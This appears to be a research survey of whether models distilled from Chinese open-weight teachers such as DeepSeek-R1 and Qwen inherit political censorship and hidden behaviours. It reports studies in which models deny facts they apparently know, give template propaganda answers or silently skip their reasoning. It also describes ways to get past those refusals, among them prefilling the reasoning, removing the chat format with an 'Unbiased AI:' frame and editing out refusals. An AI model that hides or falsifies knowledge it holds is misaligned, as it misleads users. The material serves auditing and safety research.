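# Inherited censorship and hidden behaviors from distilling untrusted open-weight models

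## How a model can take over another model's censorship

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and retrain it. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Since early 2025, many of the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and developers in many countries use them as teachers or build directly on their weights. Chinese law requires AI services to censor political content. Many of the Chinese models decline to answer questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the status of Taiwan, recite official language or deny documented facts, whereas models from other countries answer.

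A developer who distills a censored model usually wants its skill at mathematics or programming. Researchers have reached results that do not obviously agree on whether the new model also inherits the censorship. The same question arises for backdoors, which are behaviors planted in a model that appear only in response to a particular input. Much of the disagreement depends on training details that the word "distillation" does not specify.

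### Distillation and its variants

In the simplest procedure, a developer collects prompts, runs the teacher on them and saves the answers. The developer then filters the answers, for instance by discarding wrong solutions to math problems, and trains the student on the remaining prompt-answer pairs. *Teaching What to Look For* (2026), a paper on video captioning, describes this as a common approach for language models.

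A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training on text uses only the token that the teacher wrote. If the student gives that token probability p, the loss is −log p, and training adjusts the student's weights to lower the sum of these losses over the whole answer. A stock reply about Taiwan in the saved answers therefore makes the student more likely to produce that wording, just as a worked proof makes it more likely to produce the proof. But if nobody asked the teacher about Taiwan, the student has no such reply to learn from, so the choice of prompts may matter as much as the choice of teacher.

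Training on output probabilities transfers more from the teacher than training on its text. The student learns to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position, including tokens the teacher might have written but did not. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) traces this method to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and training on whole teacher-written sequences to Kim and Rush in 2016. Anyone who has downloaded a teacher can compute its probabilities, but they take up a lot of storage, so *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position. The extra information could matter for censorship. Two teachers can produce the same frank sentence even if one gave a refusal a 40 percent chance at the first word and the other gave it almost none, and only their probabilities would show the difference.

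A known weakness of both methods is that the student trains on sequences the teacher wrote, but in use must continue its own, mistakes included. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) presents on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, as the remedy for this mismatch. In the most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher scores only the token the student chose. The penalty is log p − log q, where p is the student's probability for that token and q is the teacher's. Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, this penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

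Suppose the student opens a frank account of 1989 with a word to which it gives probability 0.5, while a censored teacher gives the same word 0.001. The formula gives a penalty of log 500, about 6.2, compared with zero wherever the two models agree. Training then moves the student away from the frank opening. On-policy distillation has no fixed file of teacher answers in which a reviewer could find and delete the censored ones, so a developer who wants to keep politics out of it has to look at the prompts.

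### Why developers choose these teachers

Price is one reason to distill from R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Early that year, a million tokens of output cost $2.19 from R1 and $60 from OpenAI's o1, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. Distillation uses a lot of tokens. DeepSeek's own distillation data contain 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total, according to the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). At those prices, that many tokens would have cost roughly $9,400 from R1 and $259,000 from o1.

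Licenses are another. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, note that DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 still came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, while R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 carry the MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, which allow broad use, modification and redistribution. They also report that in September 2025 Chinese models accounted for 63 percent of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. (A derivative model is one that somebody makes by further training a downloaded model's own weights.)

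R1 also writes out its reasoning between two markers before it answers, so a student model can train on both the reasoning and the answer. DeepSeek encouraged this use. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) presents the company's distilled models as a way to give more people access to strong reasoning while using less energy, and as material for research on long chains of reasoning.

Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies have kept releasing strong open models, partly because these releases attract attention, investment and talent, and that Beijing has not yet decided how to weigh openness against control.

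### Why Chinese models censor

In 2023 Chinese regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to the translation Ablove and colleagues quote, the measures require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and bar them from generating content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. In July 2023 authorities reportedly ordered at least two sites to stop offering generative AI because they had not met the legal requirements. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba obtained government approval and opened their first public products that August.

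A technical standard turns these general duties into tests. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first version, TC260-003, in March 2024. It sets the criteria for the security assessment under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. The standard refers to a list of 31 safety risks, and providers also have to check samples of their training data against it, according to the translation in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on November 1, 2025, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

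According to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions, the newer standard requires a model to produce acceptable content for at least 90 percent of 1,000 test questions. The provider must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of 300 questions drawn from it. These figures are second-hand, so the exact values may be off. If they are right, a provider can fail because its model answers too many of the questions it should refuse. CSET finds it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

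R1 came out in January 2025, before the national standard, when the 2024 version was in force. That version covers services to the public within China, so on its face it does not apply to weights downloaded by a programmer in Berlin. Yet the downloadable models censor too, and Webster describes a degree of political discipline "built into the weights themselves at release". The most likely explanation is that a company that has trained a model to pass the assessment in China wants to avoid the expense of making and maintaining a second one for everybody else.

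### Filters around the model and behavior inside it

A Chinese provider can meet these rules by placing a filter around the model or by training the model itself to refuse. These methods have very different consequences for distillation.

DeepSeek's supplement describes the filter on its own service. Software compares each user's query with a list of keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, with a review prompt containing eleven safety standards. One of these, headed "Local Policies", calls for compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions, R1 refused 5.6 percent without the filter and 27.3 percent with it. The questions span 28 categories, from family ethics to "threats to national security", so these figures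 measure general caution far more than politics. They do show that the website and the downloaded model are different systems to test.

In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues studied such filters by sending 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to the chat services of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and intercepting the traffic between browser and server. They found blocking of user queries, web searches and model answers. Blocking was very consistent for queries and much less so for answers. In some cases the model's nearly complete answer reached the user's computer, but software outside the model kept the browser from displaying it.

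A downloaded model comes without any of this software but keeps its trained behavior. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the version of R1 DeepSeek distributes for local use still censored questions about China, usually by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock answer in official language.

A developer who collects a teacher model's answers through a provider's online service, rather than from a downloaded copy, may also collect refusals that came from the service's external filter. If those refusals stay in the training data, the student learns to give them too, and the filter's censorship becomes part of the student's trained behavior.

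### Three routes

A new model can inherit censorship from a teacher model's answers, as the word "distillation" suggests, but also from its base model's weights or from pretraining data.

Developers almost always distill into an existing model, called the base model, rather than an untrained network. If the base model already evaded questions about Taiwan and the new training data doesn't cover the subject, the student may keep evading them regardless of which teacher wrote the data. A derivative model trained without a teacher can inherit censorship in the same way.

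Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The Chinese-language text available for it includes state media and official documents. Chinese rules also affect what is left out of the training data. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reports that the October 2023 draft of the technical standard would have made providers blacklist any single source with more than 5 percent illegal or inappropriate content. China finalized a separate standard for training data in April 2025. CSET translated its draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but had seen no public copy of the final text by then. A model that learned to refuse late in training may still hold the facts it withholds, but if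 its pretraining data left them out, an official-sounding answer may be the only one it has.

These routes are hard to tell apart from a model's answers alone. If a student model built on Alibaba's Qwen and trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 refuses a question about Tiananmen, the refusal could come from R1's answers or from Alibaba's earlier training. The routes can also overlap, because a teacher's answers can end up on web pages that another company later uses to pretrain a base model. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained its own base model, V3-Base, only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Text from a Chinese model could spread in the same way to developers who never chose it as a teacher.

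To tell the routes apart, researchers need a comparison in which only one of them changes. They can test the same model before and after distillation, or train a Chinese and a non-Chinese base model on identical data. DeepSeek itself has done the second.

### DeepSeek's six students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models. It had trained all six on the same data set of about 800,000 samples, starting from four models made by Alibaba and two made by the American company Meta.

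| Student | Base model | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Alibaba |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Meta |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta |

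The training consisted of two to three passes over a set of text samples. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, about 600,000 of the samples are reasoning problems. For these, DeepSeek used an intermediate version of R1 to generate several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked answers with fixed rules where possible, and for some of the rest it had DeepSeek-V3 compare the answer with a reference solution. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the model itself. For these, DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data.

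The data contain 395,285 samples of mathematics, 211,129 of code, 10,124 of science and engineering, 10,395 of logic and 177,812 labeled "general". Questions about Chinese politics, if there are any, would almost certainly fall under "general". That category makes up 22 percent of the samples but only about 6 percent of the tokens, because its answers are short. DeepSeek does not break it down further. It is unknown how many of these samples concern politics, or whether anyone added or removed censored answers.

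The six students were trained on data produced before R1 was finished. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to fine-tune V3-Base, then made the result into R1 through a second round of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. One of the rewards came from a safety model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under "predefined safety guidelines" that *DeepSeek-R1* does not set out. If R1 acquired its political censorship mainly in this second round, the students were not trained on it, and one would expect them to censor far less than R1 does. If the censorship was already in the 800,000 samples, both R1 and its students were trained on it.

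Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, whose fine-tuning data went into the "general" samples, on the prompts that R1 had censored, and V3 censored only about 13 percent of them. This is indirect evidence that much of R1's censorship came late in training. It is not proof, because the researchers had chosen the prompts for being ones R1 censored, and any other model would look less censored on such a list. They also found a few refusals among the six students, most of them on Tiananmen. In one, the student introduces itself as DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, and then declines to answer. The researchers think it plausible that some censored samples were in the distillation data, but they leave the question open.

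## Tests of the teachers: what there is to inherit

V3 looked far more open than R1 on a list of prompts that Naseh and colleagues built to separate R1's political censorship from the caution common to most models. Anyone who tests a teacher has to make that separation. The researchers first tried the only relevant collection they could find, 1,156 prompts on Hugging Face about topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. R1 censored a substantial portion of them, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. Almost any model will refuse to help someone break into a ministry's network in any country, so a high refusal rate on this collection is weak evidence of political censorship.

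### R1 on prompts that other models accept

Naseh and colleagues built a cleaner list, starting from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that the news organization China Digital Times had archived. They derived 96 categories of sensitive topics from these articles. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on the categories, and the researchers searched Twitter and Reddit posts for more. They had o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct check the prompts, and discarded any that at least one model flagged as unsafe or harmful. They then kept only the prompts that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 in English, nine in ten of them from social media.

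R1 gave a template answer to 97.3 percent of these prompts and refused the other 2.7 percent, in both cases without any reasoning. For instance, its answer to a question about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement was that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. A developer who cleans distillation data by searching for phrases such as "I cannot answer" would therefore remove less than 3 percent of R1's censored answers.

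Because of how the researchers chose the prompts, the list cannot show how often R1 censors. A further 2,880 questions give a better indication. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 for each of the 96 categories, and nobody selected them for R1's reaction. R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions in 86 categories, including every question in 66 of them. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward. These rates are very high, but the categories come from an archive of deleted articles, and the paper does not describe any check of the new questions against the reference models.

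The same selection distorts the comparison between languages. GPT-4o translated all 10,030 prompts, and R1 censored 99.57 percent of them in Chinese, 81.34 percent in Korean and 61.16 percent in Farsi. The English rate is 100 percent only because the list excludes every prompt that R1 answered in English, so it isn't evidence that R1 censors more in English than in Chinese. R1's answers vary from run to run, so even a second English run would probably give a rate slightly below 100 percent. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi are harder to dismiss. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training gave these languages less emphasis. If so, the language in which a developer queries the teacher affects how much censorship ends up in the training data.

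V3's 13 percent on the same list consisted of 1,296 template answers and 48 refusals. Most of the refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre, so a developer who distilled either model could inherit censorship on at least that subject.

### Refusals, short answers and errors

A list built around one model cannot show whether Chinese models in general differ from others. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations, which matters because a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

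When questioned in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model exceeded 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

An answer counted as "completely inaccurate" only if it missed the key components of the correct one, so an answer about the journalist Gao Yu had to mention both her profession and her arrest. DeepSeek gave such inaccurate answers in about 22 percent of cases, BaiChuan and ChatGLM in about 8 percent, and the non-Chinese models in 6 to 10 percent. BaiChuan refused the most questions but had one of the lowest error rates, perhaps because a model that declines to answer has fewer chances to answer falsely. Ranking teachers by refusals alone would therefore not show which ones give the most inaccurate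 answers.

In some errors, the model disputed the question's premise. One Chinese model, for example, replied that no official information described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Other answers left out the main point, such as one about internet censorship in China that discussed managing the internet according to law but didn't mention the Great Firewall. Others were made up. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A model that lacked the facts might produce the same sentence, so a single error of this kind is weak evidence of censorship.

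Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap. If it came only from Chinese-language training data, the language of the question should matter more than the origin of the model. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. If the gap arose only because Chinese companies had fewer resources or different customers, their models should also have done worse on 30 less sensitive questions within the set, but the gap was considerably smaller on those questions. The version of ChatGLM they tested was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which may explain why it refused less than the other Chinese models, though its academic origins could also explain this. These results are consistent with regulation as a cause, but Pan and Xu point out that their study is observational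 and does not establish one.

Pan and Xu's result for DeepSeek does not fit easily with *R1dacted*, in which refusals made up under 3 percent of R1's censored answers. Language can't explain the difference, since R1 also used templates for virtually all its censored answers in Chinese. Pan and Xu list the model only as "DeepSeek", from 2025, and they reached their models through online interfaces, so a different version or a provider's filter seems the most likely explanation. Their counting method also matters, because they searched for words such as "sorry" and "I am unable" and applied a limit of 100 characters. A long official paragraph about Taiwan would count as an answer and appear, if anywhere, among the errors.

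### Answers that leave things out

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for censorship in answers that do not appear censored. In February and March 2025 they used DeepSeek's interface to ask R1 to comment on 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive, with nearly all prompts in Chinese. Only 12 topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or a blank reply.

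For every other topic, R1's reasoning contained at least one keyword from the prompt. But in 72 cases, about 11 percent, none of these keywords appeared in the final answer. None of 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the blockage of the Suez Canal, led to either outcome. Events led to these outcomes more often than general themes did, and the topics that R1 dropped from its answers often involved criticism of the leadership or calls for collective action.

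To find subtler omissions, Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to V3, had V3 write the answers, and compared them with R1's. Words such as "objective", "transparency" and "oversight" were more common in V3's answers, while "innovation" and "enhance", both frequent in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, were more common in R1's. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two models given the same reasoning will write differently for reasons unrelated to politics, V3 also censors to some extent, and "innovation" is common in any text about the economy.

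Published censorship rates for DeepSeek's models in early 2025 therefore range from 13 percent of topics in this audit (12 blocked and 72 evaded) to more than 90 percent of questions in most of the categories in *R1dacted*. The gap is partly due to different definitions of censorship. Keyword counting treats a template answer on Taiwan as relevant because it contains the word "Taiwan", but template answers were the most common form of censorship in *R1dacted*.

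They cannot explain why R1 skipped its reasoning in every censored answer that Naseh and colleagues collected, yet produced reasoning on all but 12 of the 646 topics here, which came from the same archive. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter moderation in the distilled models that *R1dacted* tested, but the high rates in that paper come from the full R1. The invitation to "comment on this social issue" may have prompted more reasoning than a pointed question from Reddit, or DeepSeek's interface may have treated the prompts differently. Nobody seems to have run one study's prompts under the other's conditions.

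### Facts the models hold and deny

If a teacher gives a false answer, a distiller would want to know whether the teacher lacks the fact or is suppressing it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, mainly using two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Xinjiang and the Dalai Lama. The researchers sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using ten to tune their methods and 90 to test them.

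The scoring ranked falsehoods below refusals, so the selection favored questions the model answers falsely over those it always refuses. Rates on this set, like those on the *R1dacted* list, therefore don't measure how often Qwen3 answers falsely in ordinary use.

The researchers gave each question a list of facts, more than 1,500 in total, which they extracted from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini and verified with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The lists are only as reliable as these two American models, which matters more for disputed casualty figures than for undisputed facts, such as the Goddess of Democracy being a symbol of the 1989 protests.

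A single answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45 percent of the facts on average, and 37 percent of its answers contradicted at least one. But over ten answers to the same question, it stated 69 percent of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. A model that didn't know the facts could hardly do this by chance. Casademunt and colleagues then tried to elicit the remaining facts without giving the models any information on the sensitive topics.

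One of the best methods removed the chat format. A chat model normally receives its input with special markers around each turn, and censorship training presumably acts on the reply that follows them. The researchers instead gave the model a plain-text document containing a question, an evasive answer by a "Chinese AI", a short analysis of that answer's flaws, and the label "Unbiased AI:". The model then continued the text. On Qwen3-32B, this cut the share of answers with a falsehood from 37 to 17 percent.

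Another method put 16 general-knowledge questions before the sensitive one, with correct answers the same model had given earlier. This worked about as well, but random chat exchanges in the same position also helped. The longer context may therefore weaken the censorship without making the model more inclined to be honest.

Both methods also worked on larger models. The honesty score in the table is a 0 to 100 rating of accuracy and completeness, and "with examples" refers to the 16 prior questions.

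| Model | Honesty score, asked plainly | Honesty score, with examples | Answers with a falsehood, asked plainly | Answers with a falsehood, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 66.1 | 36.6% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15.3 | 76.9 | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26.9 | 74.6 | 43.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 50.5 | 43.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 94.0 | not tested | 3.9% | not tested |

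Retraining worked best on the smaller Qwen model. After training on honest answers about unrelated matters, it stated 73 percent of the facts over ten answers, up from 26 percent. Editing the same model to suppress refusals cut its refusal rate from 17.6 to 0.6 percent, but the share of its answers containing a falsehood rose from 45 to 58 percent. Counting only refusals would make this edit look successful, because a model that no longer refuses can still deny the facts.

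R1's knowledge is also easy to elicit. When Naseh and colleagues started R1's reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeating them where necessary, R1 reasoned and answered on 97.86 percent of their prompts. This figure includes all answers that avoided the censored format, correct or not.

The Qwen models could also detect their own falsehoods. Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. It flagged 81 percent of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the truthful ones. Its success rate, averaged across the two groups, was 86 percent, against 92 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers had left out ambiguous answers, which probably made the task easier. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate worked less well, and with the smaller model it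 did worse than guessing. Another detector, which needed less compute, read the model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on pairs in which the model's statement was identical, but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. Its average success rate was 71 percent on the larger model and 83 percent on the smaller.

This is mildly encouraging for a distiller, because the teacher could screen its own answers before they enter the training data. The screening would still miss about a fifth of Qwen3-32B's falsehoods, and no elicitation method eliminated falsehoods either. The best result among the censored models came from R1-0528 without the chat format, which gave falsehoods in 5.6 percent of its answers, close to GPT-4.1-mini's 3.9 percent.

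When Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen on Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions and answers, its truthfulness on the sensitive questions rose, but it fell when they used answers to the same instructions written by a DeepSeek model. The choice of teacher apparently mattered even though the instructions were not about Chinese politics. However, the researchers compared these data sets on their ten tuning questions, which are far too few to provide strong evidence.

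### Models from outside China also refuse

On some tests, American models refuse political prompts at least as often as Chinese ones. For *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed, and half were sensitive Chinese prompts that the researchers had rewritten for several countries. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 63 percent of the prompts, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B refused 39 percent and GPT-4o refused 37 percent.

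The Chinese half came from what looks like a larger version of the Hugging Face collection that Naseh and colleagues had rejected, and the researchers worded the prompts bluntly to set off the models' safeguards. In a milder version, they asked each model only whether it could answer questions about the topics in the prompt. Qwen's refusals dropped to 5 percent and GPT-4o's to 7 percent. Most of the original refusals were therefore reactions to the request or its wording, not to the subject. Llama's refusal rate in the milder version was 27 percent, but that excludes the 87 percent of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. The study also provides no evidence about R1, because the model it calls "DeepSeek R1" is one of the distilled students, built on Llama.

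Still, a refusal on a political subject does not establish Chinese influence. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, with a much gentler prompt. They used "Tell me about" prompts to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3 percent of the more than 156,000 responses were refusals. The researchers found censorship, by refusal or by omission, in models from all the regions, but it was mostly aimed at the provider's home audience.

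To separate political censorship from general caution, a test has to keep the request the same and change the country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models, setting the same political request in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. This extends the matched-pair test, which compares a question about a topic sensitive in China with one about a comparable topic elsewhere. The overall gap between Chinese and American models depended on which models were included. The pattern within the Chinese models was clearer, as they refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with collective action than with criticism alone, even if the action was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not produce that pattern, but it is consistent with Chinese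 censors' known tendency to worry more about mobilization than about complaints.

### Which test for which form

A student could copy any of these forms of censorship without the others, so counting only refusals can miss most of what it has inherited.

| Form in the teacher | What to test in the student |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Matched pairs, with a comparison of refusal rates between China and elsewhere |
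| Template answer | Whether the reply addresses the question, and whether the same wording returns on different questions |
| Omission | Whether the answer includes facts that most other models mention |
| False denial | Each claim against a checked list of facts, over several answers to the same question |
| Skipped reasoning | Whether reasoning disappears on sensitive questions only |

Several of these tests need an outside standard. To detect omissions, Noels and colleagues counted a description of a politician as censored if it left out an achievement or crime that enough of the models mentioned. This is practical, but it works only while most of the models in the comparison are uncensored. If many of them have learned from the same Chinese teachers, most could omit the same fact, and the test would miss it.

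Every test should vary the language of the questions. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese-made models they tested shifted from refusal toward deflection when the questions were in Chinese, so a student could pass a refusal test in English and still evade questions in Chinese. An auditor should also run the student's weights directly, without any provider's filter.

A student might also acquire a tendency that none of the test questions trigger. An auditor would have to look inside the model to detect it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a recurring pattern of internal activity in a DeepSeek-R1 model and in Qwen3 that the researchers associate with alignment to the Chinese government. They used 30 neutrally worded questions, on subjects from Tiananmen to press freedom, to measure how much this pattern causes censored answers. The same method could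 in principle compare a student with its base model, if the auditor has the weights of both.

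## Audits of students already released

DeepSeek's six students are a natural place to look for inherited censorship, because anyone can download them and DeepSeek has described how it trained them. Three research groups tested some or all of them in 2025 and got very different results. One group found almost no censorship in any of the six. Another found that the larger Llama-based student refuses to discuss criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, and a third found that Qwen-based students skip their reasoning on most politically sensitive prompts. All three tested models that DeepSeek published in January 2025, so most of the disagreement must come from the tests.

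### Fifteen to thirty prompts in ten thousand

Naseh and colleagues gave each student the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored. Each student censored only 15 to 30 of them (0.15 to 0.30 percent), mostly prompts about Tiananmen. The Llama-based 70B student had the lowest rate and the Qwen-based 32B student the highest, but the counts are too small to rank the students reliably.

The students' censored answers also looked different from R1's. The 32B student left its reasoning empty, as R1 does, on seven prompts, and no other student did so on more than three. In the remaining cases, the students wrote some text in the reasoning section, sometimes incoherent, before refusing or giving a template answer.

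One of these cases is the student that introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 before declining to answer. A user had asked how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits". The student gave the introduction in place of its reasoning, then answered with a refusal that begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and matches, word for word, the one R1 gives when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The student seems to have produced two memorized replies in a row. If it had only picked up a general caution about China, it would probably have worded its own refusal, so the example supports the researchers' guess that the distillation data included some censored samples.

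### Searching for topics the student avoids

A fixed list of questions can only reveal censorship that its makers expected. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, therefore built a program that gets the topics from the model itself. It repeats four steps:

1. The program asks the model about a seed term, which at the start is just "a sensitive topic". It also writes the first words of the model's reasoning, for instance "I remember the full list of topics I should avoid includes", and the model continues with a list.
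2. The program keeps the first ten items, translates any Chinese ones into English so that it can compare them, and drops those that match terms it already has.
3. For each new term, the model writes six requests for help with that term and then tries to answer them, now without the forced opening. If the model declines to write or to answer at least half of them, the term counts as refused.
4. Refused terms join the pool of seeds, and the program picks one at random for the next round.

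A language model then groups the refused terms into topics, and the model under test ranks them by sensitivity through many pairwise comparisons.

Rager and colleagues first tested the search method on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data are public and cover 36 topics. The search recovered 83 percent of the topics. Asking the model directly what it refuses recovered 77 percent with fewer prompts, so the search added little here. It helped much more on the Llama-based 70B student, where it found the Chinese political topics that direct questions about the model's rules did not bring up.

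The student's list is mostly in Chinese. It includes Xi Jinping, negative judgments of Chinese leaders, Chinese government policies, violations of the party's leadership and anything that might damage the country's image. Covid vaccination and the Russian invasion of Ukraine are also on it. The grouped topics cover Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang, as well as protests, human rights and censorship itself. They also cover subjects that most models treat carefully, such as medical advice and fraud. Some entries are noise, including a stock apology for not having learned to answer the question yet.

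Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek started from, produced a list that mentioned "politically sensitive topics" in general terms, but it refused none of the China-specific categories in the researchers' comparison.

The search produces a list of topics but does not measure how often a user would meet a refusal. Each model also writes its own test requests, so the student and its base did not answer the same questions, and Tibet may never have come up in the Llama search. Even with these limits, the result is hard to reconcile with the 15 censored prompts that Naseh and colleagues counted for the same student. Xi Jinping appears in their 10,030 prompts more often than any other person, so if the student declines half of all requests about him, it should have censored far more than 15.

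### Empty reasoning in the Qwen-based students

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested the Qwen-based students with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 1,455 prompts likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. They measured how often the answers contained refusal phrases and, separately, how often the student closed its reasoning without writing anything, which they call "thought suppression".

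The table sets their figures for the sensitive prompts beside those from *R1dacted*.

| Student | Censored, of 10,030 prompts that R1 censored | Refused, of 1,455 sensitive prompts | Reasoning skipped, same 1,455 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.26% | 25% | 60% |
| Qwen-7B | 0.29% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen-14B | 0.29% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen-32B | 0.30% | 44% | 75% |
| Llama-8B | 0.25% | not tested | not tested |
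| Llama-70B | 0.15% | not tested | not tested |

For the three students in both audits, the refusal rates alone are about a hundred times higher than the censorship rates in *R1dacted*.

The students also refused sensitive prompts more often than harmful ones. The 32B student, for example, refused 44 percent of the sensitive prompts and 26 percent of the harmful ones. The difference in skipped reasoning was much larger. At least 95 percent of the refusals on sensitive prompts came with empty reasoning, while no student skipped its reasoning on more than about 5 percent of the harmful prompts or 3 percent of the harmless ones.

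On another 33 to 44 percent of the sensitive prompts, depending on the student, the model left its reasoning empty and then answered without any refusal phrase. Many of these answers were official statements. Asked about the geopolitical consequences of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the 32B student replied that there is no "Taiwan issue" and that China is committed to peaceful development. The students refused most often on Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests, and mostly gave official statements on Taiwan and Tibet. In the examples from Naseh and colleagues, R1 also refuses on Tiananmen and gives official statements on Taiwan.

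The official style sometimes appeared in answers to prompts that didn't mention China. When a prompt asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, the 7B student answered that "in China, we adhere to the core socialist values". An American company's product built on this student could give a similar answer to a question about cults.

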